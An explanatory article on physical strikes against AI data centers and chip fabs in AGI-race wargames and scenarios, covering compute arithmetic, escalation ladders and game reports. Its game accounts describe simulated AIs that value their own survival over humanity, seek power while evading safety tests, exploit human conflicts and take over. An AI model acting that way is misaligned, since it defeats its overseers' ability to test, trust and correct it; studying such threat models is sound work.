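# Kinetic strikes on data centers and chip fabrication plants in simulated AGI crises

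## What a strike on compute is and how a crisis exercise plays one

A kinetic strike on compute is a physical attack, with missiles, drones or bombs, on the hardware behind advanced AI. "Compute" means the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and the capacity those chips provide. The targets can be data centers, which house, power and cool large numbers of chips, or semiconductor fabrication plants (fabs), which make the chips.

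Strikes on compute come up mostly in exercises and writings about a race between states, usually the United States and China, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all of them, though each exercise sets its own definition of AGI. In some exercises people play governments and companies, in others they sit round a table and advise a leader, and some are written stories. A player whose country is losing the race may decide that spying and hacking are no longer enough and order an attack on the rival's hardware. No organiser appears to have published a count of how often players do this, so the evidence is scattered reports.

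### Why AI hardware makes a target

Training a large AI model means doing arithmetic at extreme speed for weeks, and a leading project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to do it, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, describes how each chip is designed, fabricated and packaged before it is installed in a server in a data center.

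The data centers at the end of that path are big and visible. In Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a database that draws on satellite images and permits, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, ranks first by power, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, ranks first by compute, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute). According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000, and sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

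The 86 large sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026, so an attacker who destroyed all of them would leave more than half intact. The United States also has far more compute to target than China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) puts its share at over 90%. (Focus Taiwan's lower figure of 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026 covers contract manufacture of every kind of chip.) TSMC is also building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography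 machines that print the finest features. When a player in a game attacks "the fabs", the term is shorthand for a supply chain with several bottlenecks, and a hit on a memory or packaging plant could also stop AI chip production.

### Stock and flow

A missile strike on a data center reduces the stock of installed chips, while a strike on a fab reduces the flow of new chips arriving each month and leaves every installed chip running.

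The distinction matters more because the flow of new compute is so large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so roughly two thirds of the compute that existed at the end of that year had been added during it. The total capacity of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

Suppose a country's stock of compute doubles every nine months, and an attacker destroys all of it in one night but leaves deliveries running. Deliveries over the next nine months will equal the stock that was destroyed, so the country will be back at its old level in roughly nine months. If the attacker destroys only a share *p* of the stock, recovery takes roughly 9 × log₂(1 + *p*) months, which is a little over eight months for 90% and about five for half.

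Now suppose the attacker stops all new chips but leaves the data centers alone. Nothing changes on the first day, but the country has half the compute it would otherwise have had after nine months, a quarter after eighteen and an eighth after twenty-seven. This greatly helps a player who expects the race to last for years but does almost nothing for one who believes that a rival will finish in three months. For this reason, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that acting on chip manufacture gives leverage at an earlier stage of AI development.

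In places, the arithmetic makes both the attacker and the defender look stronger than they would be. Replacement chips need buildings and power, which the attacker has just wrecked. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that even in peacetime, delivered chips may take additional time to come online, so a strike on a fab would not stop the chips already waiting for installation. A much fuller model in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* supports the same basic mechanism, in which new supply soon makes up for most of the damage to installed compute, provided the defender keeps building at the planned pace. That is a big condition, because investors may not want to finance buildings that are being bombed.

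"Delay" means how much later a struck project reaches a given AI milestone than it would have without the strike, which is different from the time it takes to rebuild. Suppose the country that lost 90% of its stock is aiming for a milestone that requires two and a half times the compute it had before the attack. It gets there about four months late, although rebuilding took more than eight, because the lost chips are only part of the larger stock it was going to need anyway.

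### The ladder, and what changes at the top

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile steps ordered from mild to severe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes one for attacks on AI projects, as part of its argument that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for sole AI dominance and that this threat deters such bids. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

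The escalation starts with espionage, in which agencies read a developer's internal messages and break into staff devices. Covert sabotage comes next. Insiders or hackers steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), spoil a training run so that the result disappoints, or make chips fail more often. Then come overt cyberattacks, which visibly knock out a data center or its power plant, or delete code. Physical attacks on data centers or the power plants that serve them are the next step, above what the authors call the "kinetic threshold". The last step is a wider conflict, with attacks on many data centers or threats to things unrelated to AI. The authors think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds quieter routes, including pressure on supply chains and information campaigns that feed local resentment of data centers and their power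 and water projects.

A kinetic strike differs from covert sabotage in three ways. First, it is easier to attribute. Training runs also fail by accident, so the victim of a careful cyberattack may not know that anyone attacked, let alone who. The victim of a missile knows at once that it was attacked and can usually work out where the missile came from, though a drone launched from a nearby van is harder to trace. Second, people die. Data centers and power plants have staff, and some have neighbours, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues advise building large data centers far from cities. Third, a missile that lands in Texas or Inner Mongolia is an armed attack on the soil of a nuclear power, whose government then has a recognised claim to self-defence and a public that expects it to act on that claim. The government also can't keep the attack quiet, as it could with covert sabotage, once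 a burning campus is on the evening news.

Fabs fit this ladder awkwardly. Hendrycks and colleagues list tampering by insiders at a fab among the covert steps, but their kinetic step names only data centers and power plants. The fabs that matter most to American AI are also in Taiwan. A Chinese player who bombs them damages the American supply of chips without attacking American soil, and may start a war over Taiwan that would look much the same if AI did not exist.

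### Destroying, seizing and blockading

Accounts of games often record that something happened to Taiwan and chips became scarce. For example, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises years of playing the role-play game Intelligence Rising and notes that teams sometimes used hard power, mostly over Taiwan, with possible effects on semiconductor supply. That description fits at least three different acts.

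A player who destroys a fab cuts off its supply of new chips for everyone, including the attacker. A strike on TSMC would hurt China because it would also cut off the country's supply of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's compute.

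A player who seizes a fab wants to keep it producing chips and redirect them, but it is doubtful that this would work. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a fab needs complete, qualified production lines, service engineers, spare parts and continual adjustment. Much of that comes from foreign firms, which would presumably stop supplying it, so troops could take the building intact and still get no chips out of it.

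A blockade leaves the fab intact but keeps finished chips from leaving and inputs from arriving. Chipmaking can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in the same work, so one missing input can halt output. A blockade may end in weeks, and the blockading state can lift it in return for concessions. A destroyed fab stays out of the supply for years, and no concession can reverse the destruction. An account that records only "chip supply disrupted" omits these differences and does not show whether a player was willing to bomb anything.

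### Who decides what the strike does

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort wargames by size, from discussions of an hour or two, through tabletop exercises, to wargames that last for days. For strikes, it matters more whether a move has consequences. The same order, such as a Chinese leader telling the military to destroy the largest AI data center in Texas, could have consequences in one exercise and none in another.

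In an adjudicated game, a player orders a strike and someone else rules on what it achieves. The ruling can come from a facilitator's judgement, a set of rules or tables, a roll of dice, or a "white cell", a group of people whose only job is to rule on moves. In Intelligence Rising, the teams commit to their moves without seeing each other's, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once, with the help of scores for things like military and cyber power. The facilitator has to decide quickly whether the missiles get through, how many chips they destroy, and how long the site stays offline. The American team then chooses its response, which is a real choice by people who did not want the strike to happen. The players' next moves therefore depend on a damage ruling that is someone's opinion or a rule written beforehand. If the facilitator rules that one strike ends the American program,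 the players will conclude from that ruling that strikes work.

In a discussion exercise, participants only recommend actions. The organiser gives them a prompt, such as an American company being months from superintelligence, and asks what they would advise. If one participant proposes a strike and another objects, the facilitator asks both for their reasons. Nobody has to decide whether the missiles hit, because the recommendation does not change the scenario. If there is a next stage, the organisers have generally fixed it in advance. Participants can only guess how the United States would respond. This format can show how experienced people reason about a strike, but they do not have to deal with the consequences of what they recommend.

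In a written scenario, the author decides whether the Chinese leader orders a strike, whether the missiles hit, and whether Washington retaliates. Planners have used such scenarios since at least the 1960s to prepare for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. An author has time to study the site and think about repair crews and spare chips, which a facilitator running a game does not. But nobody challenges the author's choices, and the Americans in the story do what the author expects of Americans. A strike in a scenario is therefore evidence of what one or a few careful people found believable.

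Reports from all three formats may include the sentence "China struck the data center", but the reader needs three more facts to interpret it. The first is what triggered the attack, which could be a capability the rival had just reached, a fear of losing the race, or a war already under way for other reasons. The second is how the target responded. It might have hit back in kind, escalated, negotiated, or absorbed the loss and moved its surviving chips to one project. The third is how effective the players, the facilitator or the author assumed the attack to be. To judge this, the reader needs to know what share of the country's compute was lost, whether new chips kept arriving, and how much later the rival reached its goal, as well as that the data center was destroyed.

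## Repeated role-play games and attacks by the side that is behind

In Intelligence Rising, small teams act as governments and technology companies racing to build very advanced AI. Three of its designers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported the lessons the three drew from them. A single game can end in an attack because one player is reckless. If the losing side attacks in game after game with different players, it becomes more likely that the situation leads to the attacks.

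Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived the game after a three-person AI role-play at Oxford in 2017 that ended badly, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. For the first two years players could do almost anything. The designers wrote fixed rules in 2019, moved the game online in 2020, and barely changed the core rules during the 43 games. They built it mainly to teach officials, executives and students that radical change from AI, and its dangers, are plausible. They did not set out to measure how often governments would attack each other.

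### How a round works

The four teams are the governments of the United States and China, an American company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). Each team usually has two or three players. The teams race towards "radically transformative AI" (RTAI), meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In the game, RTAI can be either AGI, which here means a single AI agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised AI tools that can together do almost anything. Teams reach RTAI by working up a four-level chart of technologies.

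Each round represents two years and takes about half an hour. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, gives four to six rounds per game. The teams bargain with each other, then each commits to any two policy actions its players can describe, such as signing a treaty, bribing a rival's engineers or closing a strait to shipping. With only two actions, an American president who uses one on the next election (the game holds one every second round) and the other on unemployment has none left to deal with a Chinese laboratory. At least one action must be public. If the other is secret, the facilitator settles it in private. Each team also divides its AI researchers among projects, openly or in secret.

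Teams take policy actions by spending from four scores: hard power (military force), soft power (influence and persuasion), cyber power, and budget. Another score, which players call "talent", measures a team's capacity for AI research. In the version the facilitators describe, it combines researchers, data and compute. A missile that hits a data center therefore does the same kind of damage as one that hits an office full of engineers, and the facilitator has no obvious way to distinguish the loss of installed chips from the loss of future deliveries. Players fought over compute so much that the designers eventually added a separate mechanism for it, at a participant's request, but they do not say how many of the 43 games used it.

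According to the briefing slides, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and a five or a six counts as a success. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes early rules in which a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it put on a research project. If one success is enough, a leader with four dice on the final project succeeds about 80% of the time, since the chance that all four fail is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. If an attack removes three of those units of talent, the leader's chance of success falls to 33%. An attacker can therefore gain a lot without destroying the project, but the weakened leader still succeeds one time in three.

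A team wins if it develops RTAI safely, or if one of its four scores stays at least three points ahead of every other team's for a full round. Everyone loses if a team develops RTAI without enough safety work, which the facilitator usually settles with another roll, or if a shared score called global stability reaches zero. Stability starts at seven out of ten and often falls to two or three by the fourth round, partly because the American and Chinese teams harm each other. A government that attacks late in the game therefore risks making everyone lose, including itself.

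### What the runner-up does

The facilitators report that in "quite a few games" the team that was second in AI attacked to stop the leader from reaching RTAI, and they label this behavior "bad losers". The attacker is usually a bloc of a government and its national company. Players on the Chinese government and Tencent teams often spend most of the game at the same table planning joint moves, although the facilitator has introduced them as separate teams. The bloc in second place can be either China with its company or the United States with one of its own.

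The facilitators' example of an attack is a cyber operation without weapons. China and Tencent discover, through published research or spies, that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI. They launch a joint cyber operation to halt the work or, failing that, to be in a position to steal the result if Alphabet succeeds. This differs from the executive summary of the 2024 preprint, where Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the "loser" uses military actions to keep the "winner" from deploying its AI. The fuller account lists soft, hard and cyber power together as the means of attack. It is safer to read "quite a few" as the number of games in which the runner-up attacked by some means, and to treat the number in which it used armed force as smaller and unknown.

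The facilitators explicitly mention kinetic attacks on a rival's AI effort only once, in a footnote. They write that a government may resort to one when the other country's leading companies take too few safety measures. The government must also either disagree with its rival about how much those measures matter or worry more about national security than about AI safety. The second alternative is unclear, but it probably means that a government may strike a careless rival even when the carelessness is not its main complaint. The facilitators saw such attacks more often from China, typically when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were skimping on safety to beat each other. They do not say how many games included such attacks, or whether the attackers aimed at data centers, offices or something else.

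Several things in the game encourage players to hack before they bomb. Players seemed to feel that a cyberattack broke fewer norms. A team can also build up cyber power in secret, which it can't do with an army. Hacking can both damage a rival and steal its research, and theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across all the games. Sometimes one team got so far ahead in cyber power that it won outright before anyone had built RTAI.

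Hard power rarely played a major role before the last rounds, when it became one of the runner-up's ways to slow the leader down. Players on a last turn also have no later rounds in which to face the consequences, which may make force more tempting for them than it would be for a real government.

### Taiwan, and what losing chip supply does

When players used force earlier, it was usually over Taiwan or in a naval blockade of China. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading reason for China's moves against Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and took control of TSMC's plants. The facilitators do not define "most recent", but if they mean the 15 games they list from 2023 and 2024, China seized the plants about five times.

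These players wanted the fabs in working order. In some games China restarted production and increased its own compute, an optimistic outcome for an invader because fabs depend heavily on foreign firms. In the facilitators' other examples, China blockades the island or otherwise disrupts its chip exports. No one bombs a fab in any of the examples. The Taiwan games are good evidence that players see chip supply as worth a war, but they provide little evidence about whether players would destroy it.

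The seizures hurt the American side because American and other Western companies had to make do with the limited supply of chips from plants outside Taiwan. The facilitators admit that they may have understated the damage. They had assumed that TSMC's Arizona plant would be producing by 2026 or 2027, but at the time of writing they expected 2028. They also note that the plant would have much less capacity than the Taiwanese ones.

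Even so, the facilitators conclude that disrupting the supply of compute tends to slow AI progress without stopping it, and that Taiwan is important when it comes up but does not determine the outcome. This makes sense because a leader that loses its deliveries keeps the chips it already has, as well as its researchers and data, which count towards the same talent score. The facilitators do not say how much slower the American teams became, and a game with two-year turns could not measure the delay precisely, so it would have to be estimated with models of chip production.

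Slowing a rival also harms the attacker. In the facilitators' example, China's blockade of chip exports provokes an American response that lowers global stability, although the two sides contain the escalation. The facilitators report that such disruptions generally leave the teams with more mistrust and less stability. For a Chinese team that is far behind with several rounds left, the extra time might be worth that harm. If Alphabet will finish next turn, the blockade does the same harm and Alphabet finishes anyway, which may be why players near the end turned from the chip supply to attacks on the leader itself.

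### What sets an attack off

The facilitators worry most about an attack when a rival is about to deploy RTAI. They think the runner-up is likely to feel justified in attacking then, because the first state to have RTAI may gain, or appear about to gain, a permanent advantage over all the others. If no treaty protects the independence of the states that lose the race, their leaders may see the rival's success as a threat to their country's existence and prefer a risky attack to waiting. Years of running the game made the facilitators considerably more concerned about a direct military conflict over AI.

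The other motive is safety. A government that fears an unsafe AI has a reason to strike the leader only if the leader is careless. But the facilitators say they often saw strong safety work come to nothing because a state that was behind started a conflict anyway, to prevent its adversary from locking in its power and values. Even a leader who does everything right technically does not remove this fear of lock-in. Safety work might even strengthen it, since Beijing would see an AI that reliably does what Washington wants as a more dependable instrument of American power.

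Theft of AI research can bring the crisis on sooner. The facilitators found it surprisingly common, late in the game, for one bloc to lead in cyber power while the other led in AI research. If the bloc with stronger cyber power steals the other's research on the final turn, both may suddenly be close to RTAI. Sometimes the blocs then negotiate, sometimes nobody reacts in time and both roll for safety, and sometimes the theft sets off a quick exchange of cyber or military attacks. The facilitators list poor security as one of the most likely causes of a conventional or nuclear war in the closing stages of a race.

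Negotiations did not reliably prevent any of this. When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the race often led to talks near the end of the game, but these usually failed under time pressure. In the few games where the two sides agreed to slow down or to build RTAI together, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. Some of these defections led to fighting in the closing minutes.

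The facilitators propose an agreement, made before anyone has RTAI, that the winner will respect the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. If the losers believed it, they would have much less reason to attack. But the promise would be hard to trust, because the winner could break it once it had RTAI. The facilitators suggest building technical measures into the AI itself, with outside oversight to confirm that developers installed them. That would mean letting a rival inspect a state's most sensitive project, and the facilitators concede that cooperation on that scale has no precedent. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided such an agreement protected Western states, because they judged that outcome far better than a global catastrophe.

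The games give a threatened government little reason to hope that the leader will hold back voluntarily. In almost all of them, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay for safety. No team ever took it, even though many of the players were already worried about AI risk before playing.

### What follows an attack

The facilitators report that military conflict never improved the end of a game and generally made safe deployment less likely. It destroyed data center capacity and killed or scattered AI researchers, and safety research was lost as a result. It also gave the survivors a strong incentive to deploy quickly, in the confusion, before the next attack. The facilitators ruled that attacks did real damage to compute, but they give no figure for it.

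A strike intended to delay deployment can instead speed it up by giving the leader an incentive to rush. For example, an American company might expect to finish in a year and want to spend half of that year on safety tests. If China destroys its largest data center, the company has less compute, so the work should take longer, but every additional month gives China more time to attack again. Skipping the tests saves six months. If the strike delays the work by less than that, the company deploys sooner than it would have without the strike, with a less safe system. Whether a strike delays deployment therefore depends on how much safety testing the leader can skip, as well as on how many chips the strike destroys.

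In a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. The players and the facilitator of one such online game, which may or may not be one of the 43, later published accounts of how it happened. The American team had spent six game years negotiating a treaty under which the US and China would police their own companies and stop nearly all work on more capable AI. Meanwhile China's player, who had played before, used secret moves to build a large lead in cyber power and was close to winning through that lead alone. The Americans quietly agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on cyber weapons. Alphabet's player went much further and openly researched the last technology needed before an attempt at AGI.

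China's player then spent three points of hard power on a military attack against Alphabet and seven points of cyber power to damage its servers and block an American military response. The conventional attack hit the company's headquarters in California. Alphabet lost so much talent that it had only one unit left to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The United States responded with a larger strike, using strategic nuclear weapons against China's technology companies and cyber forces. The strike failed because the Chinese-led coalition's cyber power was already too widely spread for the strike to remove. China then spent years validating the safety of its own system, deployed it successfully and used it to impose its rule on the world.

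In that game, the soldiers attacked an office and its staff, and only the hackers went after the machines. It is therefore not a clean case of a kinetic strike on compute, though a summary might say that China struck the leading AI developer and stopped it. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator told him, in a private call, that the world would condone military force. The American team might have reined in Alphabet itself, but it had already used both of its actions for the round, and one of its players recalled having about two minutes to think.

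That ending also complicates the claim that conflict never helps. By the facilitator's account, the attack stopped a rushed attempt at AGI, and the AI that eventually arrived was safe. But the game also involved a nuclear strike, brought America close to collapse and ended with one government in charge of everyone. Alphabet's player thought his own attempt would probably have been safe, because the teams had done a lot of safety research by then. If he was right, the attack did great harm and prevented none. Whether conflict "never improves" the outcome depends on what would have happened without the attack, which nobody played out.

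### What the 43 games cannot settle

The findings rest on the memories of three people who designed and ran the game and co-wrote the paper about it. The facilitator was supposed to fill in a form after each game, but forms exist for 17 of the 43 games. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client. A fourth author, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a digest of that facilitator's forms and collected their answers separately. The three facilitators then worked together to sort the answers into groups. This was a sensible way to organise recollections, but it did not produce counts, so the findings use phrases like "quite a few" and "a few" instead of numbers.

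The form asked facilitators to rate how strongly each of eleven themes had featured in the game, including military actions or threats. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not publish those ratings. The ratings would show how warlike the 17 games were, but not how many strikes on compute they contained, because the theme covers both bombing a data center and threatening to invade Taiwan.

The facilitators also influenced what they were observing. They ruled on nearly every free-form action on the spot, and they acknowledge that different facilitators handled some rulings differently. They compared notes between games, so agreement among three facilitators is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. A facilitator who has watched several trailing sides attack may come to expect it, and may narrate the next crisis so that attacking seems natural (the private call in the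 California game shows how little it takes to do this).

Most of the players came from circles that already cared about AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and the game spread by word of mouth. The facilitators ran 21 games in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and eight online. None took place in China. Their reports that "China" tends to take safety seriously, or that it strikes when American companies are careless, therefore describe what mostly American and European players imagine a Chinese leadership would do. The facilitators also say that players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that confidence in a role does not prove accuracy.

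The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality. Avin and colleagues listed this as a limitation in 2020, explaining that it made the game more dramatic and kept the politics recognisable. It also compresses a crisis that might take decades into four hours, which leaves less time for the slow trust-building that the facilitators consider the best hope of a good outcome. They were later surprised by how well the faster pace matched real events, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2020, at least for the technology, though governments have not sped up to match.

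Avin and colleagues drew on more than 30 events played before the online version existed. The hostile moves they mention are espionage, sabotage, poaching staff, tariffs and interference with AI hardware, but not armed attack on a rival's AI project. Their list is openly incomplete, so such attacks may have gone unmentioned. But the online version also introduced formal conditions for winning and losing, and a player who knows exactly what a rival needs to win has a stronger reason to stop it.

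No further results on attacks appear to have come out since the 2024 preprint. The 2025 journal version covers the same 43 games and excludes all games that used a "policy tree", a menu of AI regulations that the designers introduced in 2023. Those games would make a useful comparison, because players with better peaceful options might attack less. CSER has promised papers that evaluate the exercise through player surveys, but they focus on how playing affects people's views of AI.

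## Single games described by their players

Players of Intelligence Rising spend several simulated years working up to a crisis, while an exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, begins when the crisis is only months away. In one session of that exercise, missiles destroyed data centers and much of the world's compute. The evidence for this is a couple of sentences in one participant's notes. This session appears to be the only game with a published first-hand account in which someone used weapons on the machines themselves, since the soldiers in the California game attacked an office.

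### How an AI Futures game runs

The exercise shares its premises with *AI 2027*, a written scenario of very fast AI progress that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Play starts in April 2027, according to Parzival's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, an invitation to a session in Munich that quotes the organisers' description. By then an American company has built an AI that outdoes human programmers, and China has stolen the model's weights and runs its own copy. The organisers chose this moment because it is the last one in their scenario they consider close to a robust prediction, and they expect governments to consider extreme moves only after it. Hosts can use a different date. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, in its *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, announced a session in which play starts in January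 2028, when the leading American company has an AI that works like a remote employee.

The players play the American government, China, the leading company's managers, its safety team, and the press and public. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. A turn takes ten to thirty minutes and represents one to three months.

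Steven Adler played the AIs in a game of about a dozen people, which he recounts in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll at the end usually settles whether the AI is safe, but in Adler's game a player pursued the AI's goals. He first rolled dice to determine its values, and got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. A player in that position has a stake in every data center. Players who fear the AI also have a reason, apart from national rivalry, to attack its computers.

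The organisers say that there are always cyberattacks, Taiwan sometimes gets invaded, and a few games escalate to a world war. They do not say how many games included an invasion, or whether anyone in those wars fired at data centers or fabs. Cyberattacks occur in every game partly because of the starting position, in which China has already stolen the weights.

### The missiles

The game with the missiles was a variant called "Optimal China", in which China was competent, alarmed about AI, and unwilling to accept either human extinction or American dominance through AI. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. The AI's player drew its goals from a range of good and bad ones and got an AI that sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehavior,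 which this AI would not commit. Play began about nine months before superintelligence, and the AIs won easily.

During the game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centers that held much of the world's installed compute. Taiwan became even more important, because one month of its chip production now made up a larger share of the world's compute. The participant points out that the same shift could happen without an attack. For example, a far more efficient kind of AI might need a different chip, and the chips already installed would then matter much less.

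The participant does not say who attacked whose data centers, why, or how the target responded. China might have struck American sites to stop superintelligence, the United States might have struck Chinese sites to protect its lead, or someone might have been trying to destroy the AI itself. The size of the loss is weak evidence that American sites were among the targets. If compute in the game was distributed roughly as it is in reality, with most of it in American hands and perhaps a tenth in China's, missile strikes on China alone could not have destroyed much of the world's stock. American sites were therefore probably hit, but this does not show that China fired first.

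The session ran under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not identify who said it or who was there. The participant therefore doesn't give their own role or name the other players, so a reader cannot tell whether they ordered the strike, were its target or only watched. The rules probably don't explain why the notes omit who attacked, because the same notes describe China's weak bargaining position. The notes are mostly about how persuasive AIs might become, and the missiles may have seemed like one incident among many.

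Notes like these can show that somebody in the game launched missiles at data centers, that the facilitator allowed it, and that the strike did great damage in the game. The facilitator decided how much damage the strike did, so it isn't evidence of what real missiles would do. The notes can't show how often players do this. The participant mentions missiles in one of their two games, but people are more likely to write about games that surprised them, and nobody has published a list of the others. The notes also can't show why the attacker fired, because a witness knows another player's reasons only if that player explains them. In the California game, the player who ordered the attack did explain his reasons.

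The exercise's organiser later added some figures on compute concentration. One company's AIs made up about 20% of all running AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point in the game. The five largest groups of AIs controlled roughly 90% of the world's compute. A strike alone could produce such a jump in one company's share. If a company runs 20 of every 100 AIs and missiles destroy the computers behind 60 of the other 80, it ends up with half of the total without adding any chips. Neither the organiser nor the participant says that this happened, but a strike on the wrong data centers can increase the relative power of whichever AI survives, and in this game the humans had most to fear from the surviving AIs.

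The participant also reports that the AIs exploited every conflict between humans, and that once AIs passed a certain level of capability, everyone of strategic importance needed AI advisers. A leader deciding whether to launch missiles might therefore have been advised by an AI with its own interest in the decision, though the participant does not connect the advisers to the strike.

### What China had to bargain with

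By contrast, the humans easily won the same participant's earlier game. The American president was more competent and more worried about AI than the players expect a real one to be, and led a successful international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible.

The participant attributes much of the difference to leverage, which depends on what happens to each side if the talks fail. If China refuses a pause proposed by the United States, the United States can return to the race and will probably win it, though with some risk that the AI takes over. China is therefore happy to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the earlier game, China could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. When China proposes the pause, the Americans lose very little by refusing, unless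 they are worried about an AI takeover. Even if China is ahead on safety and devotes all its resources to closing the compute gap, it may still have nothing to offer a leader who does not want a deal.

The two games are not a controlled comparison. The participant does not say which goals the AI had in the earlier one, and friendlier goals could also explain the humans' easy win. But the argument about leverage is plausible without the games, and it helps explain why a trailing government might consider missiles. If that government credibly threatened to destroy data centers, the leader would also have something to lose if talks failed, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence to work. The participant reports no such threat. If nobody made a demand before the strike, it could have delayed the leader but not secured a treaty.

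The organiser agreed that China's position was rough but thought it could have played more boldly. The organiser would like to run the game again to see whether China could win by pushing harder for a deal early on, and does not argue for earlier or larger strikes.

### Nine months to act

Even the earliest possible deal in this game comes nine months before superintelligence. If each turn covers one to three months, China gets three to nine turns. It can't close the compute gap by building fabs in that time, because a leading fab takes years to build. Theft helps less than it would have earlier, because China has already stolen the leading model in the standard starting position, and it can't copy chips over a network. A treaty needs partners and a way to verify compliance. Only cyberattacks, threats and force still work within weeks.

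The start date also affects which targets make sense. With so little time left, data centers are a better target than the chip supply. The fabs become urgent targets only after the installed chips are gone, which fits the order of events in "Optimal China". After that, a player who takes Taiwan could draw level with the leader or pull ahead. If the two sides are level, neither has spare months for safety work, so taking the island could make the race more dangerous, even if fairer.

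The organisers sensibly start the game late, because they think earlier government intervention is unlikely and later events are too uncertain to script. But this means the players inherit every decision that governments made before the first turn. A competent and alarmed Chinese government would presumably have become alarmed some years earlier, and could have stockpiled chips, protected its data centers, and sought an agreement while the American lead was smaller. China's players were given such a government without the years it would have had to prepare.

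### Games that moved towards war

In an adapted version of the exercise, players struggled over compute, but nobody used weapons to settle it. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how 19 leaders of the animal movement played it in Warsaw in September 2025. The organisation, which is concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, wanted to know whether the movement's campaigning methods would still work amid rapid AI progress. Over four rounds and three hours, pairs of players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and others. The game opened in January 2029, with China exporting an AI-run system for raising caged chickens. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

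The United States tightened its controls on chip exports. China sped up its own compute production and made a deal with the European Union for chip components. An agreement to pause AI development soon collapsed. China then began to stockpile food, and by the last turn the signs of mobilisation pointed towards a third world war.

Sentient Futures reports no attack on compute. The organisers wrote for animal advocates and may have left out military details, but they would probably have mentioned a missile strike on a data center, since their list of highlights includes an attempt to assassinate the American president. In the moves they do report, trade controls targeted China's supply of chips, and China responded by finding chips elsewhere. They do not explain what prompted the controls. The game ended before the expected war began, so it can't show whether the players would have bombed data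 centers during the war.

The organisers had already run the exercise once unchanged and once with an earlier animal scenario, and they say that every run ended in escalation between the United States and China. The same team ran all three games from the same basic design, which weakens this as evidence. They describe their starting scenario as an amateur forecast and say that the game was limited by how well players could think like their characters. The AI race seems to have occupied even players who came to discuss animals, and next time the organisers would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the race.

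War came sooner in The Endgame, which D. Scott Phoenix designed and tested in Berkeley with about 40 players over three rounds. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer who took part recalls that the United States and China went to war early, but gives no cause and mentions no strike on compute. The rules, which the participant criticizes, may explain why fighting started so easily. Players could declare an action, such as a Chinese cyberattack on the United States, without using up any stock of money, chips or weapons, and only the game master's discretion limited them. The game also had just two states, because the European Union's players had found little to do in an earlier version, and the participant suspects that a world of two opposed states presupposes a conflict.

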